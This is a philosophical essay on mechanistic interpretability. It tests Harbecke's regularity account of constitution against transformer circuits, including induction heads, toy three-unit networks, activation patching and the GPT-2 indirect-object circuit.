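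The disagreement is easier to understand after separating the act of writing from what is written. Clara takes a second to write "222" on her paper, but the figure is still there when she adds. Likewise, the head writes only at layer 1, but what it wrote is still available in later layers.

Unlike Clara's figure, the head's output need not remain recognisable. Suppose the stream at some position is (3, 0) and the head adds (0, 2), which makes (3, 2). If a later layer adds (1, −2), the stream becomes (4, 0). The head's (0, 2) is still a term in the unrolled sum, but nothing in the vector now reflects it. The head computes (0, 2) at a definite location, but whether the result remains in the stream at later layers depends on what those layers add.

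### Features that share neurons

Researchers often want to explain a model's behaviour by what its activations encode, such as whether a word is plural, rather than by whole heads or layers. These encoded properties are called *features*, and several of them can share the same neurons. Suppose the sum of two neurons' values encodes how strongly the model represents a word as plural, and their difference encodes how strongly it represents the word as capitalised. If the values are 3 and 1, the sum is 4 and the difference is 2. To raise the sum to 6 without changing the difference, a researcher must change both neurons, setting them to 4 and 2.

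The two features have the same layer, position and neurons, so the thin sense of "part" makes them identical, as it does the statue and its clay. But they can't be identical, since a researcher can change one without changing the other. Harbecke could avoid the contradiction by saying that a single region belongs to two types, one for each feature, but then either both features satisfy the containment clause or neither does. Only the regularity conditions could show that copying a plural ending depends on the first feature and not on the second.

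Trained networks use such shared codes. Geiger and colleagues discuss a network that determines whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, answering yes if both pairs match or if neither does. A natural algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. In earlier work, Geiger and others could not find separate groups of neurons that held these two intermediate results. They did find the results after rotating a layer's activation space, which means describing it with new axes, just as n₁ and n₂ can be described by their sum and difference.

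Redrawing the graph with a node for each new axis gives the two features different locations. But a layer has only as many independent axes as neurons, so if it encodes more features than that, no rotation can give each feature its own axis.

Redrawing the graph too freely is also dangerous. Geiger and colleagues report a proof by Sutter and colleagues (2025) that if one may recode a network's activations in any reversible way, then under mild conditions any network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task that is small enough to fit. One could therefore draw a graph that gives each step of an algorithm a location even if the algorithm has little to do with how the network works, so containment in such a graph would not count as evidence.

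Shiller quotes a stricter rule that David Chalmers suggested in 1996. Under this rule, a system should have a different physical region for each component of the algorithm it implements. Chalmers called this the easiest way to keep the components independent but didn't fully endorse it. The rule would exclude the shared codes as well as the artificial ones.

Geiger and colleagues prefer to choose which recodings to allow based on the purpose of the explanation. Even an artificial recoding lets researchers control the network in principle, but it is unlikely to help them predict how the network will handle new inputs. They think this limitation may justify allowing only linear recodings, such as rotations, but note that some small networks use codes that no linear recoding reveals.

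### When an output becomes an input

The order of influence described above applies to a single pass over fixed tokens. When a model generates text, it uses the vector at the last position to choose a token, which becomes the next input. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* points out that in a standard transformer, the result of a higher layer can reach a lower one only through the chosen token.

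If someone else supplied all nine tokens in the example, layer 12 at position 5 has no influence on layer 1 at position 9. But if the model chose the tokens at positions 6 to 9, layer 12 at position 5 does have an influence, because it helped determine those tokens. In both cases, the server could have processed the tokens one at a time, in the same clock order.

Whether a chosen token is inside the phenomenon depends on what one wants to explain. If the phenomenon is the prediction of one token, that token is the output and marks the boundary. If it is the writing of a whole sentence, the tokens along the way are inside it, just as the figures on Clara's paper are inside the process from question to answer. The graph for the sentence joins the graphs of the separate passes with an edge from each chosen token to the next input.

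Generation also makes it harder to say when a pass happens. To save work, servers store the keys and values from earlier positions, which later tokens need for attention. When the model predicts the tenth token, it therefore relies on calculations that the server may have carried out before the ninth token existed. Without the store, the server would have to repeat the same calculation at position 2 for each of what can be dozens of later predictions. If we count events by where and when they occur in the hardware, that calculation is one event with the store and dozens without it, but in both cases the graph can have a single node for layer 1 at position 2 of this text. That node is part of many predictions, which is not a problem because different wholes can share a part.

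### Is this still inclusion in space and time?

One can argue that graph containment amounts to ordinary containment in space and time. In the simplest kind of implementation that Geiger and colleagues describe, each variable of an algorithm corresponds to its own set of variables in the system that carries it out. Suppose those lower-level variables are physical states of the GPUs, each with a place and a time, and that the connections have physical counterparts too. If φ's subgraph is contained in ψ's, the physical states that realise φ are among those that realise ψ, so the region φ fills, however scattered, lies within the region ψ fills.

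Geiger and colleagues don't draw this conclusion themselves, and it doesn't extend to everything they count as implementation. It works for heads and layers, but not for features that share neurons, because those features have no separate sets of physical states. Geiger and colleagues say that what carries a piece of information need not be a neuron or a group of neurons. Sometimes researchers can identify the carrier only by the operations that would change it, and it is hard to say where such a carrier is located during a pass in which nobody performs them.

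A sceptic could reply that even for heads the physical region is irrelevant. Token position 9 comes after position 5 in the text, but the two need not be in that order on a chip. A server could wait an hour between two layers, or run them in different buildings, without changing the graph. In a brain, such changes can matter. Dewey (2024), in *Anatomy's role in mechanistic explanations of organism behaviour*, discusses how a barn owl locates a sound in the dark. A sound from 30 degrees to the right reaches the right ear 66 millionths of a second before the left. Nerve fibres from the two ears enter a cluster of cells from opposite sides, and the cells that respond are those where the two signals arrive together. Their position therefore indicates the direction of the sound.

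The length of the fibres and the travel time of the signals are part of the owl's computation. Dewey argues that a list of the working parts and the causal links between them would leave out something constitutively relevant. A similar list for a transformer, if it includes the weights, leaves out nothing constitutively relevant to the function the transformer computes. So place and time, in the ordinary sense, matter to the owl's computation in a way they don't to the transformer's.

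The containment clause, however, refers only to parts and wholes, which a graph has, and not to distance or duration. Computer science also has its own notions of place and time. Geiger and colleagues note that the variables of a Turing machine, a theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, can be the cells of the tape at successive moments. A cell and a step locate a symbol in the computation, whatever the machine is made of, just as a layer and a token position locate an activation. On this view, graph containment differs from containment in physical space and time but can play the same role in the definition of constitution.

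Location in a transformer's graph can't play this role as well as location in space and time. We can see that Anna is singing in the living room without knowing what her singing causes, so her location is independent evidence about whether the singing is part of the duet. A transformer's graph maps which values depend on which others, so a location in it already contains some causal information. It doesn't contain all of it, since a head that contributes nothing to the prediction of "B" still has a place in the pass, just as the ashtray has a place in the car. But where one activation feeds into another, their locations reflect that causal relation, so those locations can't be independent evidence against it.

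## Earlier layers as constituents, as causes, or as both

Once a researcher has specified the phenomenon, graph locations show whether a head's activity lies inside it. In the circuit that continues "A B … A" with "B", the previous-token head marks B's position as "preceded by A". The table gives the result for three phenomena someone might want to explain. The third concerns the *score* of "B", the number the model uses to calculate the probability that "B" comes next.

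| Phenomenon | Its location | The marking of B's position |
|---|---|---|
| The whole completion, from prompt to prediction | layers 1 and 2 | inside, so a candidate constituent |
| The induction head's attending to B's position | layer 2, final position | outside and upstream, so not a constituent but a cause |
| The raised score of "B" | the output, after layer 2 | outside and upstream, so not a constituent but a cause |

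The marking causes the attending, which in turn raises the score of "B". The marking also satisfies containment for the completion, but Harbecke's definition has regularity conditions and the coverage clause as well, so the marking is only a candidate constituent so far.

The table also explains the two uses of the term "induction head". Researchers who include the first-layer copying in the induction head have something like the whole completion in mind, while those who reserve the name for second-layer heads are describing the attending. The two groups can agree about everything the network does and still disagree about whether the previous-token head is "part of induction".

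### Layers and levels

Like Anna's first note, which is part of the duet and brings Ben in, the marking can be a constituent of one thing and a cause of another. Harbecke's theory supports this with rules about mechanistic levels. Levels in this sense are sets of types of activity, and they have nothing to do with a transformer's layers or with the size of things. Three of the rules in *Regularity Constitution and the Location of Mechanistic Levels* matter here:

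1. Every type belongs to exactly one level.
2. If one type constitutes another, it is on the same level or a lower one.
3. If one type causes another, they are on the same level.

The marking causes the attending, so by rule 3 the two share a level although they are in different layers. If the marking also helps to constitute the completion, then the completion is on a higher level, because it can come about in more than one way. For example, a model may continue "Ada" with "Lovelace" because it learned the name in training, without attending to earlier text in the prompt. For Harbecke, an alternative mechanism of this kind places a phenomenon strictly above its constituents. The marking then can't also cause the completion, because rule 3 would put the two on one level, which contradicts rule 1.

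This argument depends mainly on Rule 3. Harbecke takes the rule from Craver and Bechtel, who claimed in 2007 that causation in neuroscience stays within a level, and he admits that it is a strong assumption. Anyone who thinks that parts can cause their wholes will reject it. Mierau and colleagues also adopt the rule, but only for explanations in the cognitive and biological sciences.

The rule has an awkward consequence for the third phenomenon. We can naturally say that the completion as a whole raises the score of "B", and that the marking does too. If both are true, the rule puts the completion and the marking at the same level as the score, and so at the same level as each other.

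This may be avoidable with another of Harbecke's rules, that if a phenomenon with constituents causes an effect, the effect must also have a constituent on the lower level. We can therefore distinguish the model's answering "B" from the raised number at the final position. The completion causes the answer, and the marking causes the raised number, which helps to constitute the answer. But we can then no longer say that the completion raised the number.

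### Three units and no constituents

The marking is a constituent of the completion only if it belongs to a minimally sufficient condition whose members together fill the completion's region. Two very small networks show how hard it is for a condition to be minimally sufficient and also fill the region. Neither the networks nor the calculations about them come from a published source.

Network one recognises the phrase "ice cream". It has three artificial neurons, or *units*. In layer 1, unit a is on when the text contains "ice", and unit b is on when it contains "cream". In layer 2, unit c is on when a and b are both on. The phenomenon is the recognition of the phrase, which spans both layers and occurs whenever c is on. For simplicity, only units count as parts, not the connections between them.

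| a | b | c | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | on | yes |
| on | off | off | no |
| off | on | off | no |
| off | off | off | no |

Two conditions, {a, b} and {c}, each guarantee recognition and contain nothing superfluous. Coverage excludes both because {a, b} occupies only layer 1 and {c} only layer 2. The set {a, b, c} occupies both layers, but it isn't minimal, because c alone guarantees recognition. So under the full definition, the recognition has no constituents, although three units produce it and nothing else is involved.

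If we drop the coverage clause, all three units qualify, but no single condition includes all three. Units a and b qualify because {a, b} accounts for every case of recognition, and c qualifies because {c} does too. The two conditions can't be alternatives in one formula, because either makes the other redundant.

The same difficulty arises in any chain of causes, because the earlier activities guarantee the later ones. If some members of a condition guarantee another, we can drop the guaranteed member, so the condition wasn't minimal. When the phenomenon extends over the whole chain, coverage requires the condition to do so too, but minimality removes the later links. The difficulty doesn't arise for the duet, because Anna's singing doesn't guarantee Ben's.

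In Harbecke's main example, however, the condition must include later activities besides the brief activation of the NMDA receptors, in order to cover the hours that potentiation lasts. But if the activation and the events around it guarantee those later activities, the later ones are redundant.

The two attention heads also form a chain. On a suitable prompt, the marking guarantees that the induction head attends to B's position and copies "B", as long as that head works normally. The copying in turn guarantees the prediction. The marking and the attending are therefore each sufficient, and neither fills both layers, so by the full definition neither is a constituent of the completion after all.

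### When one activity lasts into the next layer

In network two, units a and b work as before, but c copies a. Recognition occurs when b and c are both on. Unit b is in layer 1, and its output stays in the residual stream, where the final step reads it together with c.

| a | b | c | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | on | yes |
| on | off | on | no |
| off | on | off | no |
| off | off | off | no |

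The minimally sufficient conditions are {a, b} and {b, c}. Suppose each layer counts as one region, and a condition covers a layer if any of its members is in it. Then {b, c} covers both layers, so b and c are constituents. The condition {a, b} covers only layer 1, so a is not a constituent. Yet c only repeats a's result, and the network could not recognise anything without a. The definition excludes a because a influences the recognition only through c.

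This result depends on treating b's activity as only the act of writing to the stream, which is over after layer 1. If we also count what b wrote, b's activity extends into layer 2, so {a, b} covers both layers too and a is a constituent. Whether a is a constituent therefore depends, oddly, on how long we take b's activity to last.

Whole layers are also a crude measure, because a layer in a real model contains thousands of units and one active unit would be enough to cover it. If we count by single units instead, and a's unit is inside the phenomenon, {b, c} fails because it leaves out a's unit and {a, b} fails because it leaves out c's, so again there are no constituents. Excluding a's unit from the phenomenon would make a an outside cause and let {b, c} pass, but the only reason to exclude it would be to satisfy the clause, since a acts between the text and the recognition, just as c does.

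### Setting a unit against its inputs

In ordinary runs of network one, c is on only when a and b are both on. Researchers can break this link by activation patching, which replaces a unit's value in one run with its value from another. If they give the network "ice cream" and patch c to off, it doesn't recognise the phrase although a and b are both on, so {a, b} is no longer sufficient. If they give it only "ice" and patch c to on, it recognises the phrase although b is off. The only minimally sufficient condition left is {c}.

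In network two, patching c to off likewise prevents recognition when a and b are on, so only {b, c} remains. The table shows what the definition implies in all four cases.

| Network and runs | Minimally sufficient conditions | Constituents, with coverage by whole layers | Constituents, with coverage by single units | Constituents without the coverage clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, ordinary runs | {a, b} and {c} | none | none | a, b, c |
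| One, with patched runs | {c} | none | none | c |
| Two, ordinary runs | {a, b} and {b, c} | b, c | none | a, b, c |
| Two, with patched runs | {b, c} | b, c | none | b, c |

Patching therefore removes upstream units even when we drop the coverage clause. It would also remove b from network two if researchers could overwrite b's output in the stream before the final step uses it. The sufficient conditions move closer to the output as researchers become able to overwrite more points in a network.

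Without patched runs, the regularity theory admits units that nothing depends on, though a regularity theorist might leave those runs out on the grounds that a theory of mechanisms should describe how a network works when nobody interferes with it. Suppose that layer 2 of network two also contains a unit d, which copies a and which nothing reads. In ordinary runs, d is on exactly when c is, so {b, d} is minimally sufficient. This set also covers both layers, so d satisfies the full definition as well as c does. Only patching d reveals that nothing depends on it.

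### Slices of a mechanism

Harbecke's method of mechanism slices deals with both the idle copy and the disappearing upstream units. A *mechanism slice* is a set of activities in a mechanism, none of which is a direct or indirect effect of another. He designed slices for a practical problem and doesn't present them as a way to satisfy the coverage clause.

Harbecke's method for discovering constituents varies several factors and checks which combinations occur with the phenomenon. This requires every combination to be possible, but some are not when constituents cause one another. To keep a later activity going while suppressing an earlier one, a researcher has to intervene a second time, and then the cases no longer differ only in the factors under test. Harbecke also noticed that with this second intervention, suppressing the earlier activity has no detectable effect, even though that activity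 is a constituent. The effect is also lost in the patched runs of the two networks.

His solution is to test one slice at a time. In his example, a mechanism has seven activities. F₁ and F₂ together cause F₄, while F₃ causes both F₅ and F₆. F₄ and F₆ then cause F₇, and F₅ and F₇ cause the observable output. The largest slices are

{F₁, F₂, F₃}, {F₃, F₄}, {F₁, F₂, F₅, F₆}, {F₄, F₅, F₆} and {F₅, F₇}.

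Each slice is minimally sufficient for the phenomenon if suitable background conditions hold, and each of the seven activities appears in at least one slice, so all seven are constituents. Harbecke adds that the seven together are not minimally sufficient.

In network two with the idle unit, the largest slices are {a, b} and {b, c, d}. To test the first, researchers switch a and b on and off and let c follow, and they find that recognition needs both. To test the second, they set b, c and d directly and find that recognition needs b and c but not d. So a, b and c are constituents and d isn't, which seems right. Researchers have to keep the two experiments separate, because if they pooled the results, the patched values of c would again make a look irrelevant.

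To apply the method, researchers have to know which activities are causally independent of one another, and Harbecke acknowledges that they can't learn this from his theory. For a transformer, they can work out much of it from the design. Heads in the same layer can't influence one another during a pass over a fixed text, so any group of them is a slice. The marking and the attending belong to different slices, and both would count as constituents of the completion under this method.

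But the same paper's definition still includes the coverage clause, and slices make it harder to satisfy. If the phenomenon lasts as long as the mechanism takes, neither {F₁, F₂, F₃} nor {F₅, F₇} covers its full duration. The activities in the first set are the earliest in the mechanism and finish before the phenomenon ends, while those in the second include the last but start after the phenomenon begins. Complete constitution in Harbecke's sense is also impossible, because when the constituents form a chain, no minimally sufficient condition can include all of them.

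### Filling the gap with working order

Harbecke's formulas leave room for further factors in each condition, and these might be located in the missing regions. Suppose researchers sometimes disable c's unit in network one. Then a and b no longer guarantee recognition, and the condition needs a further factor w, that c's unit is working. The set {a, b, w} is minimally sufficient. It also satisfies coverage, whether we count by layers or by single units, because w is located where c is.

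So a, b and w are constituents under the full definition, but c is not, because {c} still occupies only layer 2. The definition now counts the *readiness* of the layer 2 unit as a constituent but excludes what the unit does.

The same happens with the attention heads. "Both heads are on" is a minimally sufficient condition that covers both layers, which is why the two heads could match the two singers. Researchers can switch each head on or off separately, but whether the induction head attends to B's position depends on the marking. A defender of the definition could therefore say that the marking and the induction head's readiness are constituents of the completion. But constituents are supposed to be activities, so it would be odd to include the induction head's readiness and leave out its attending.

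### Giving up the coverage clause

Researchers can avoid the clash by requiring only that constituents lie inside the phenomenon. If they also test slice by slice, both the marking and the attending qualify as constituents of the completion, but idle units do not.

Without coverage, the theory loses Harbecke's test for whether a phenomenon is identical to its constituents, and it allows a phenomenon to extend into regions where it has no constituents. Both problems follow from his reasons for including coverage. Because of the second, a researcher could in practice miss constituents. If she had found only c in network one, she would have a condition that guarantees recognition and accounts for every case of it, and the remaining definition would give her no reason to suspect that layer 1 contained two more constituents.

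A less drastic change would be to apply coverage to the full list of constituents instead of to each minimally sufficient condition. For network one, a, b and c would each have to belong to some minimally sufficient condition, and together they would have to fill the region of the recognition, and both are true. A researcher who had found only c could then tell that constituents were missing, because most of the region would still be empty. This version would also preserve a form of the identity test, because in ordinary runs recognition occurs exactly when all three units are on.

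The amended clause would need to allow for alternative mechanisms by requiring only the constituents active on a given occasion to fill the phenomenon's region. The problem of the ashtray in the cruising car would also remain, because a transformer contains many units that contribute nothing to a given behaviour, and the phenomenon's region would have to exclude them.

### Dividing the phenomenon

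A slice is a part of the mechanism, but one can also divide the phenomenon into stages. In network one, stage 1 of the recognition would occupy layer 1 and occur when a and b are on, and stage 2 would occupy layer 2 and occur when c is on. Then {a, b} is minimally sufficient for stage 1 and fills it, and {c} is minimally sufficient for stage 2 and fills it. Every unit is a constituent of its own stage, and a and b are also causes of stage 2.

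But the problem returns when we ask about the whole recognition. Stage 1 guarantees stage 2, so stage 1 is sufficient for the whole but covers only part of it, and the two stages together are sufficient but not minimally so. We also can't argue that whatever constitutes a stage constitutes the whole. *Regularity Constitution and the Location of Mechanistic Levels* notes that constitution isn't obviously transitive, because minimal sufficiency isn't. We would have to add a rule that the constituents of a stage count as constituents of the whole.

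Harbecke discusses stages only as the basis of an objection to his theory. According to this objection, if a constituent changes only a slightly later stage of the phenomenon, ordinary methods for discovering causes are enough and a theory of constitution is unnecessary. He replies that causes should be about as fine-grained as their effects, and a constituent may be too fine-grained to count as a cause of a stage. He adds that researchers often can't identify the stages.

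His example for the second reply is the tendency to conform to a group. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people judged the lengths of lines after hearing a majority give an obviously wrong answer, and many repeated it. Psychologists can record what a person says, but they can't divide the tendency inside the person's head into earlier and later parts.

Neither reply helps much with a transformer. Researchers can read every value in every layer, so they can identify as many stages as there are layers. The marking and the attending are also similar in grain, since each is an operation of a single head. The objection is therefore stronger for transformers than for the psychological cases Harbecke had in mind.

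### Choosing a phenomenon that fits

Another response is to accept that what counts as a constituent under the definition depends on the phenomenon we choose to explain, and to choose a phenomenon to which the definition applies. If we want to explain only what happens in layer 2 of network one, c is a constituent and a and b are causes. If we instead want to explain the detection of the two words in layer 1, a and b are constituents and c is an effect, and both classifications satisfy every clause of the definition.

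All three rows of the table at the start of this section are relative in this way, which is harmless because the marking has different relations to different things. But the definition would leave the first row without constituents. To satisfy it, a researcher would have to choose phenomena that last only one step in a chain. An explanation of how a model gets from a prompt to a prediction would then be a series of one-step phenomena, each causing the next, and the completion itself would have no constituents.

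The verdicts can also be hard to combine. In the models that Mierau and colleagues' software produces, a lower-level factor can be a constituent of at most one factor on the level above. But the marking of B's position can contribute to several later predictions if "A" occurs again later in the text. A researcher who treats each prediction as a separate phenomenon would have to assign the marking to one of them or draw a separate model for each. Harbecke accepts a related point that Arnon Levy made in 2016, that Harbecke's theory sorts activities into levels within one mechanism but not across different ones.

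### Replacing regularities

The trouble may come from the notion of a minimally sufficient condition, and a theory based on interventions might do better. Kistler discusses one that Baumgartner, Casini and Krickel proposed in 2020. On their account, an activity inside a phenomenon is a constituent if some intervention on it changes the activity and the phenomenon at the same time, while directly affecting at most one activity on each lower level. This account doesn't require any condition to be minimal or anything to fill the phenomenon.

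Kistler objects that this theory fails for chains too. He assumes that an intervention on a phenomenon must change its first stage, and infers that such an intervention can directly affect only the first link of the chain. Even the first link fails if other activities occur in parallel with it, as when several of a worm's sensory neurons respond to the same touch.

Patching avoids much of this, since a researcher can change a single head in any layer without changing the heads beside it. But the requirement that the two changes be simultaneous is still hard to meet. Patching *a* in network one changes whether recognition occurs, but this becomes clear only when *c* responds. Counting any change inside the recognition's region as an immediate change in the recognition would make idle units constituents, because patching them would change the recognition too.

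Craver and colleagues propose that a constituent is whatever lies causally between a phenomenon's input and its output. This betweenness account gives the expected results much more easily. In both networks, a, b and c lie between the text and the recognition, but the idle unit d doesn't, because nothing uses its output. The marking and the attending both lie between the prompt and the prediction. Patched runs, which were a problem for the regularity theory, are the natural evidence for betweenness, because they show whether a change in one unit reaches the output.

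The drawback, to which Baumgartner and Casini object, is that constitutive explanation becomes a kind of causal explanation. Kistler adds that the resulting model has no variable for the activity of the mechanism as a whole. For the two heads, the model would contain arrows from the prompt to the marking, from the marking to the attending, and from the attending to the raised score of "B". The completion would not appear in it, so the model could not represent the marking as one of the completion's constituents.

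## What circuit experiments show about constituents

Researchers who study transformers mostly draw diagrams of the kind Kistler describes, with arrows between components and no node for the behaviour as a whole. They find many of the arrows by activation patching. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) classes this method as a variant of causal mediation analysis, which studies what carries a cause's influence to its effect.

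### How activation patching works

Take the unfinished sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", an example from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. GPT-2 small usually continues it with "Mary". To test whether a particular attention head contributes, a researcher can take four steps:

1. Run the model on this *clean* prompt and record the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John".
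2. Run the model on a *corrupted* prompt, such as the same sentence with three unrelated names, and save the head's output.
3. Run the model on the clean prompt again, but put the saved output in place of the head's own. Let the model compute everything later in the usual way.
4. Compare the score difference in step 3 with the one in step 1.

This direction is called *noising*. In *denoising*, the researcher starts from the corrupted prompt and restores the head's clean output. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, define both. Let a be the clean prompt and a′ the corrupted one, and let Y(a, M(a′)) be the output measure when the model runs on a while the components M take the values they have on a′. Then

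noising effect = Y(a, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′))

denoising effect = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′, M(a′))

The noising effect measures how necessary M is, and the denoising effect measures how sufficient it is. Suppose two heads can each raise the score difference by 3 points, but together they raise it no further. Noising one head has an effect of 0, because the other still raises the score difference by 3 points, while denoising one has an effect of 3. If the model needs both heads to get the 3 points, noising one has an effect of 3 and denoising one has an effect of 0.

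A noising effect of zero is therefore weak evidence that a component is not on a causal path from the corrupted input to the change in output. In the first case, both heads are on such a path and both have a noising effect of zero. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) nevertheless takes a zero effect to mean that the component is not on such a path.

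A clear effect in a circuit experiment shows that changing a component's output in a particular way changes a particular measure on the prompts tested. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) repeats Heimersheim and Nanda's warning that such a result is evidence of a causal contribution under a particular set-up and doesn't fully explain the model's algorithm.

The result relates a head's output to a later score, and the two don't overlap in the model's graph. This result supports the claim that the head's activity is a constituent only if that activity also lies inside the phenomenon, and none of the four steps involves identifying where the phenomenon begins or ends. Replacing "Mary" with another name in the prompt would also change the scores, but the prompt is the input to the completion, not one of its constituents.

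### Circuits and the graphs they come from

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) give a common definition of a circuit as the minimal subgraph of a model that is faithful to the model's behaviour on a task. A subgraph is faithful if the behaviour stays the same when researchers disable or corrupt everything outside it. The graph starts at the model's inputs, runs through its heads and MLPs, and ends at its output scores. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) likewise require a circuit to contain a path from input to output.

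Circuit experiments show which components matter among those the researcher has already included in the graph. If the phenomenon is the whole process from prompt to scores, every node between them is inside it before anyone runs an experiment. The circuit can't include anything outside the graph, such as the training that produced the weights or the program that picks a word from the final probabilities, however much it affects the behaviour. If a researcher instead starts the graph at layer 7, the results of earlier layers become inputs, and patching can't add an earlier head to the circuit.

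Minimality here also differs from minimality in Harbecke's theory, which excludes some of the links in a chain. A circuit is minimal among the components that researchers leave working. If they disable either the previous-token head or the induction head, the model can no longer continue "A B … A" with "B", so the minimal circuit contains both. This version of minimality avoids the problem with chains, but only because it depends on whether each head is able to respond, as the earlier condition "both heads are on" did.

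Some researchers look for sets of weights instead. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) searched for weights that suffice to predict the next token from the current token alone. In Pythia 1B, which has about a billion weights, 0.17 per cent of the weights outside the embeddings produced predictions that correlated at 0.959 with those of a table of word pairs. Chang and Bergen call the result a subnetwork rather than a circuit because its weights need not belong to particular heads and layers that carry out intermediate steps. Before asking whether such a subnetwork lies inside a phenomenon, one would have to replace each weight with its uses at particular token positions.

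### Twenty-six heads and three phenomena

Wang and colleagues wanted to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John, a task they called *indirect object identification*. One name occurs twice, and the model should predict the other. They generated sentences from 15 templates and subtracted the repeated name's score from the correct name's score. Across 100,000 sentences, the average difference was 3.56, and the correct name had the higher score 99.3 per cent of the time.

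They developed *path patching* to find out which heads feed into which. The method changes one head's output only along its direct routes to a chosen receiver and holds all other heads at their original values. They started with the heads that directly affect the scores and worked backwards.

The resulting circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes. The table shows how containment treats them for two narrow phenomena. *Detecting the repetition* covers layers 0 to 6 at the positions up to the second "John", and *copying a name* covers layers 9 to 11 at the final position. (Wang and colleagues number the layers from 0 to 11.)

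| Class | Activity | Location | Detecting the repetition | Copying a name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 previous-token heads | mark the token after the first "John" | layers 2 and 4, that token | inside | outside, upstream |
| 3 duplicate-token heads | attend to the first "John" | layers 0 and 3, second "John" | inside | outside, upstream |
| 4 induction heads | attend to the token after the first "John" | layers 5 and 6, second "John" | inside | outside, upstream |
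| 4 S-inhibition heads | steer later heads away from "John" | layers 7 and 8, final position | outside, downstream | outside, upstream |
| 3 name movers | attend to "Mary" and copy it | layers 9 and 10, final position | outside, downstream | inside |
| 2 negative name movers | lower the score of the name they attend to | layers 10 and 11, final position | outside, downstream | inside |
| 8 backup name movers | take over when the name movers are disabled | layers 9 to 11, final position | outside, downstream | inside |

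If the phenomenon is the whole completion, all 26 heads are inside it. The S-inhibition heads are candidate constituents of the completion but not of either narrow phenomenon, although patching shows that they matter a great deal. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' output with their output on sentences in which "Mary" and the first "John" had swapped places. The average score difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model tended to prefer "John". These numbers would be the same whichever phenomenon a researcher had chosen.

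The last two classes are inside the phenomenon, but that doesn't settle whether they are constituents. The negative name movers make the correct answer less likely. If the phenomenon is that the model answers "Mary", a minimally sufficient condition normally doesn't need to include them. But they are relevant if the phenomenon is how far "Mary" leads, because the lead would be larger without them.

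The backup name movers usually do little, but when Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the score difference fell by only 5 per cent because the backups compensated. A regularity theorist could treat the backups as part of an alternative condition for the same phenomenon. But that alternative occurs only when someone has disabled the name movers, so a theorist who excludes runs with interference would have no examples of it.

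### Scoring a circuit

Wang and colleagues disable, or "knock out", a head by replacing its output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name repeats but keeps much of the grammar. Let M be the whole model and C the circuit, and let F be the average score difference when only the components in brackets are working. They use three criteria:

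- **Faithfulness.** The gap between F(M) and F(C) should be small. It was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's score difference.
- **Completeness.** If one removes the same set of heads from C and from M, the two should still perform similarly. For random sets and for whole classes, the gaps were small. A search for the worst sets found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87 per cent of the original score difference.
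- **Minimality.** For each head, there should be some set of other heads whose removal makes that head important. Every head passed, although for some the effect was as small as 1 per cent of the original score difference.

The second and third criteria are needed because models can be redundant. Suppose a model contains two identical chains, either of which is enough to produce the right answer. A circuit with only one chain is faithful but not complete, because removing that chain leaves the circuit with nothing, while the model still has the other chain. A circuit with both chains is complete, and it is also minimal in the sense above, since each link matters once the other chain is removed.

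Completeness partly makes up for the loss of Harbecke's coverage clause, because a large gap gives a researcher a reason to look for further constituents. In the indirect-object circuit, such a gap means the explanation is still missing something about how the model does the task.

But these scores can reveal gaps only among the components the researchers tested, and Wang and colleagues left the MLPs working throughout the main experiments. In preliminary tests, the model still performed well when they disabled any single MLP other than the first, but it couldn't do the task when they disabled all the MLPs after the first. The MLPs are inside the completion and at least some of them are necessary, but the scores don't show whether they help determine which name the model outputs or merely keep the model working.

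### Many circuits for one behaviour

Méloux and colleagues tested whether the usual criteria pick out a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, and they found 85 that reproduced the behaviour perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, they found about 536 consistent ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates.

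As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Networks trained on several logical functions at once had fewer interpretations. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

There is less disagreement about location than the count of 85 circuits suggests. Méloux and colleagues counted every circuit that made no errors, minimal or not, so the count can include both a small circuit and a larger one that contains it. Two separate circuits can also both operate in the same network, like the two identical chains. The interpretations are harder to reconcile, because they assign different computations to the same neuron. Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the simplest explanation still leaves more than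 one.

These results concern which of the contained parts are relevant to the phenomenon. All 85 circuits lie inside the same network, between the same inputs and output, so we can't use containment to choose among them. A researcher could rule some out by defining the phenomenon more narrowly, but she would need a reason for choosing that definition.

### The same parts for different tasks

A circuit can also be hard to tell apart from the circuits for other tasks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, examined six tasks, including addition and indirect object identification, in five models. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated how much each component mattered and listed the top 10 per cent. They defined a task's circuit as the components that appeared in at least half of these lists. They did this once with heads and whole MLPs as the components, and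 once with individual MLP neurons.

| | Heads and whole MLPs | Individual neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost when they disabled the task's own circuit rather than another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of the larger units were consistent across examples but not specific to a task, while circuits made of neurons were task-specific but varied across examples. One exception was indirect object identification, where disabling the neuron circuit did not change accuracy.

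The circuits also depended on the method of estimating importance. The figures above come from one method, and a second gave the same broad contrast. But when heads and MLPs were the units, the two methods' circuits for the same task shared only 23 per cent of their combined components, less than the average of 56 per cent shared by the first method's circuits for two different tasks.

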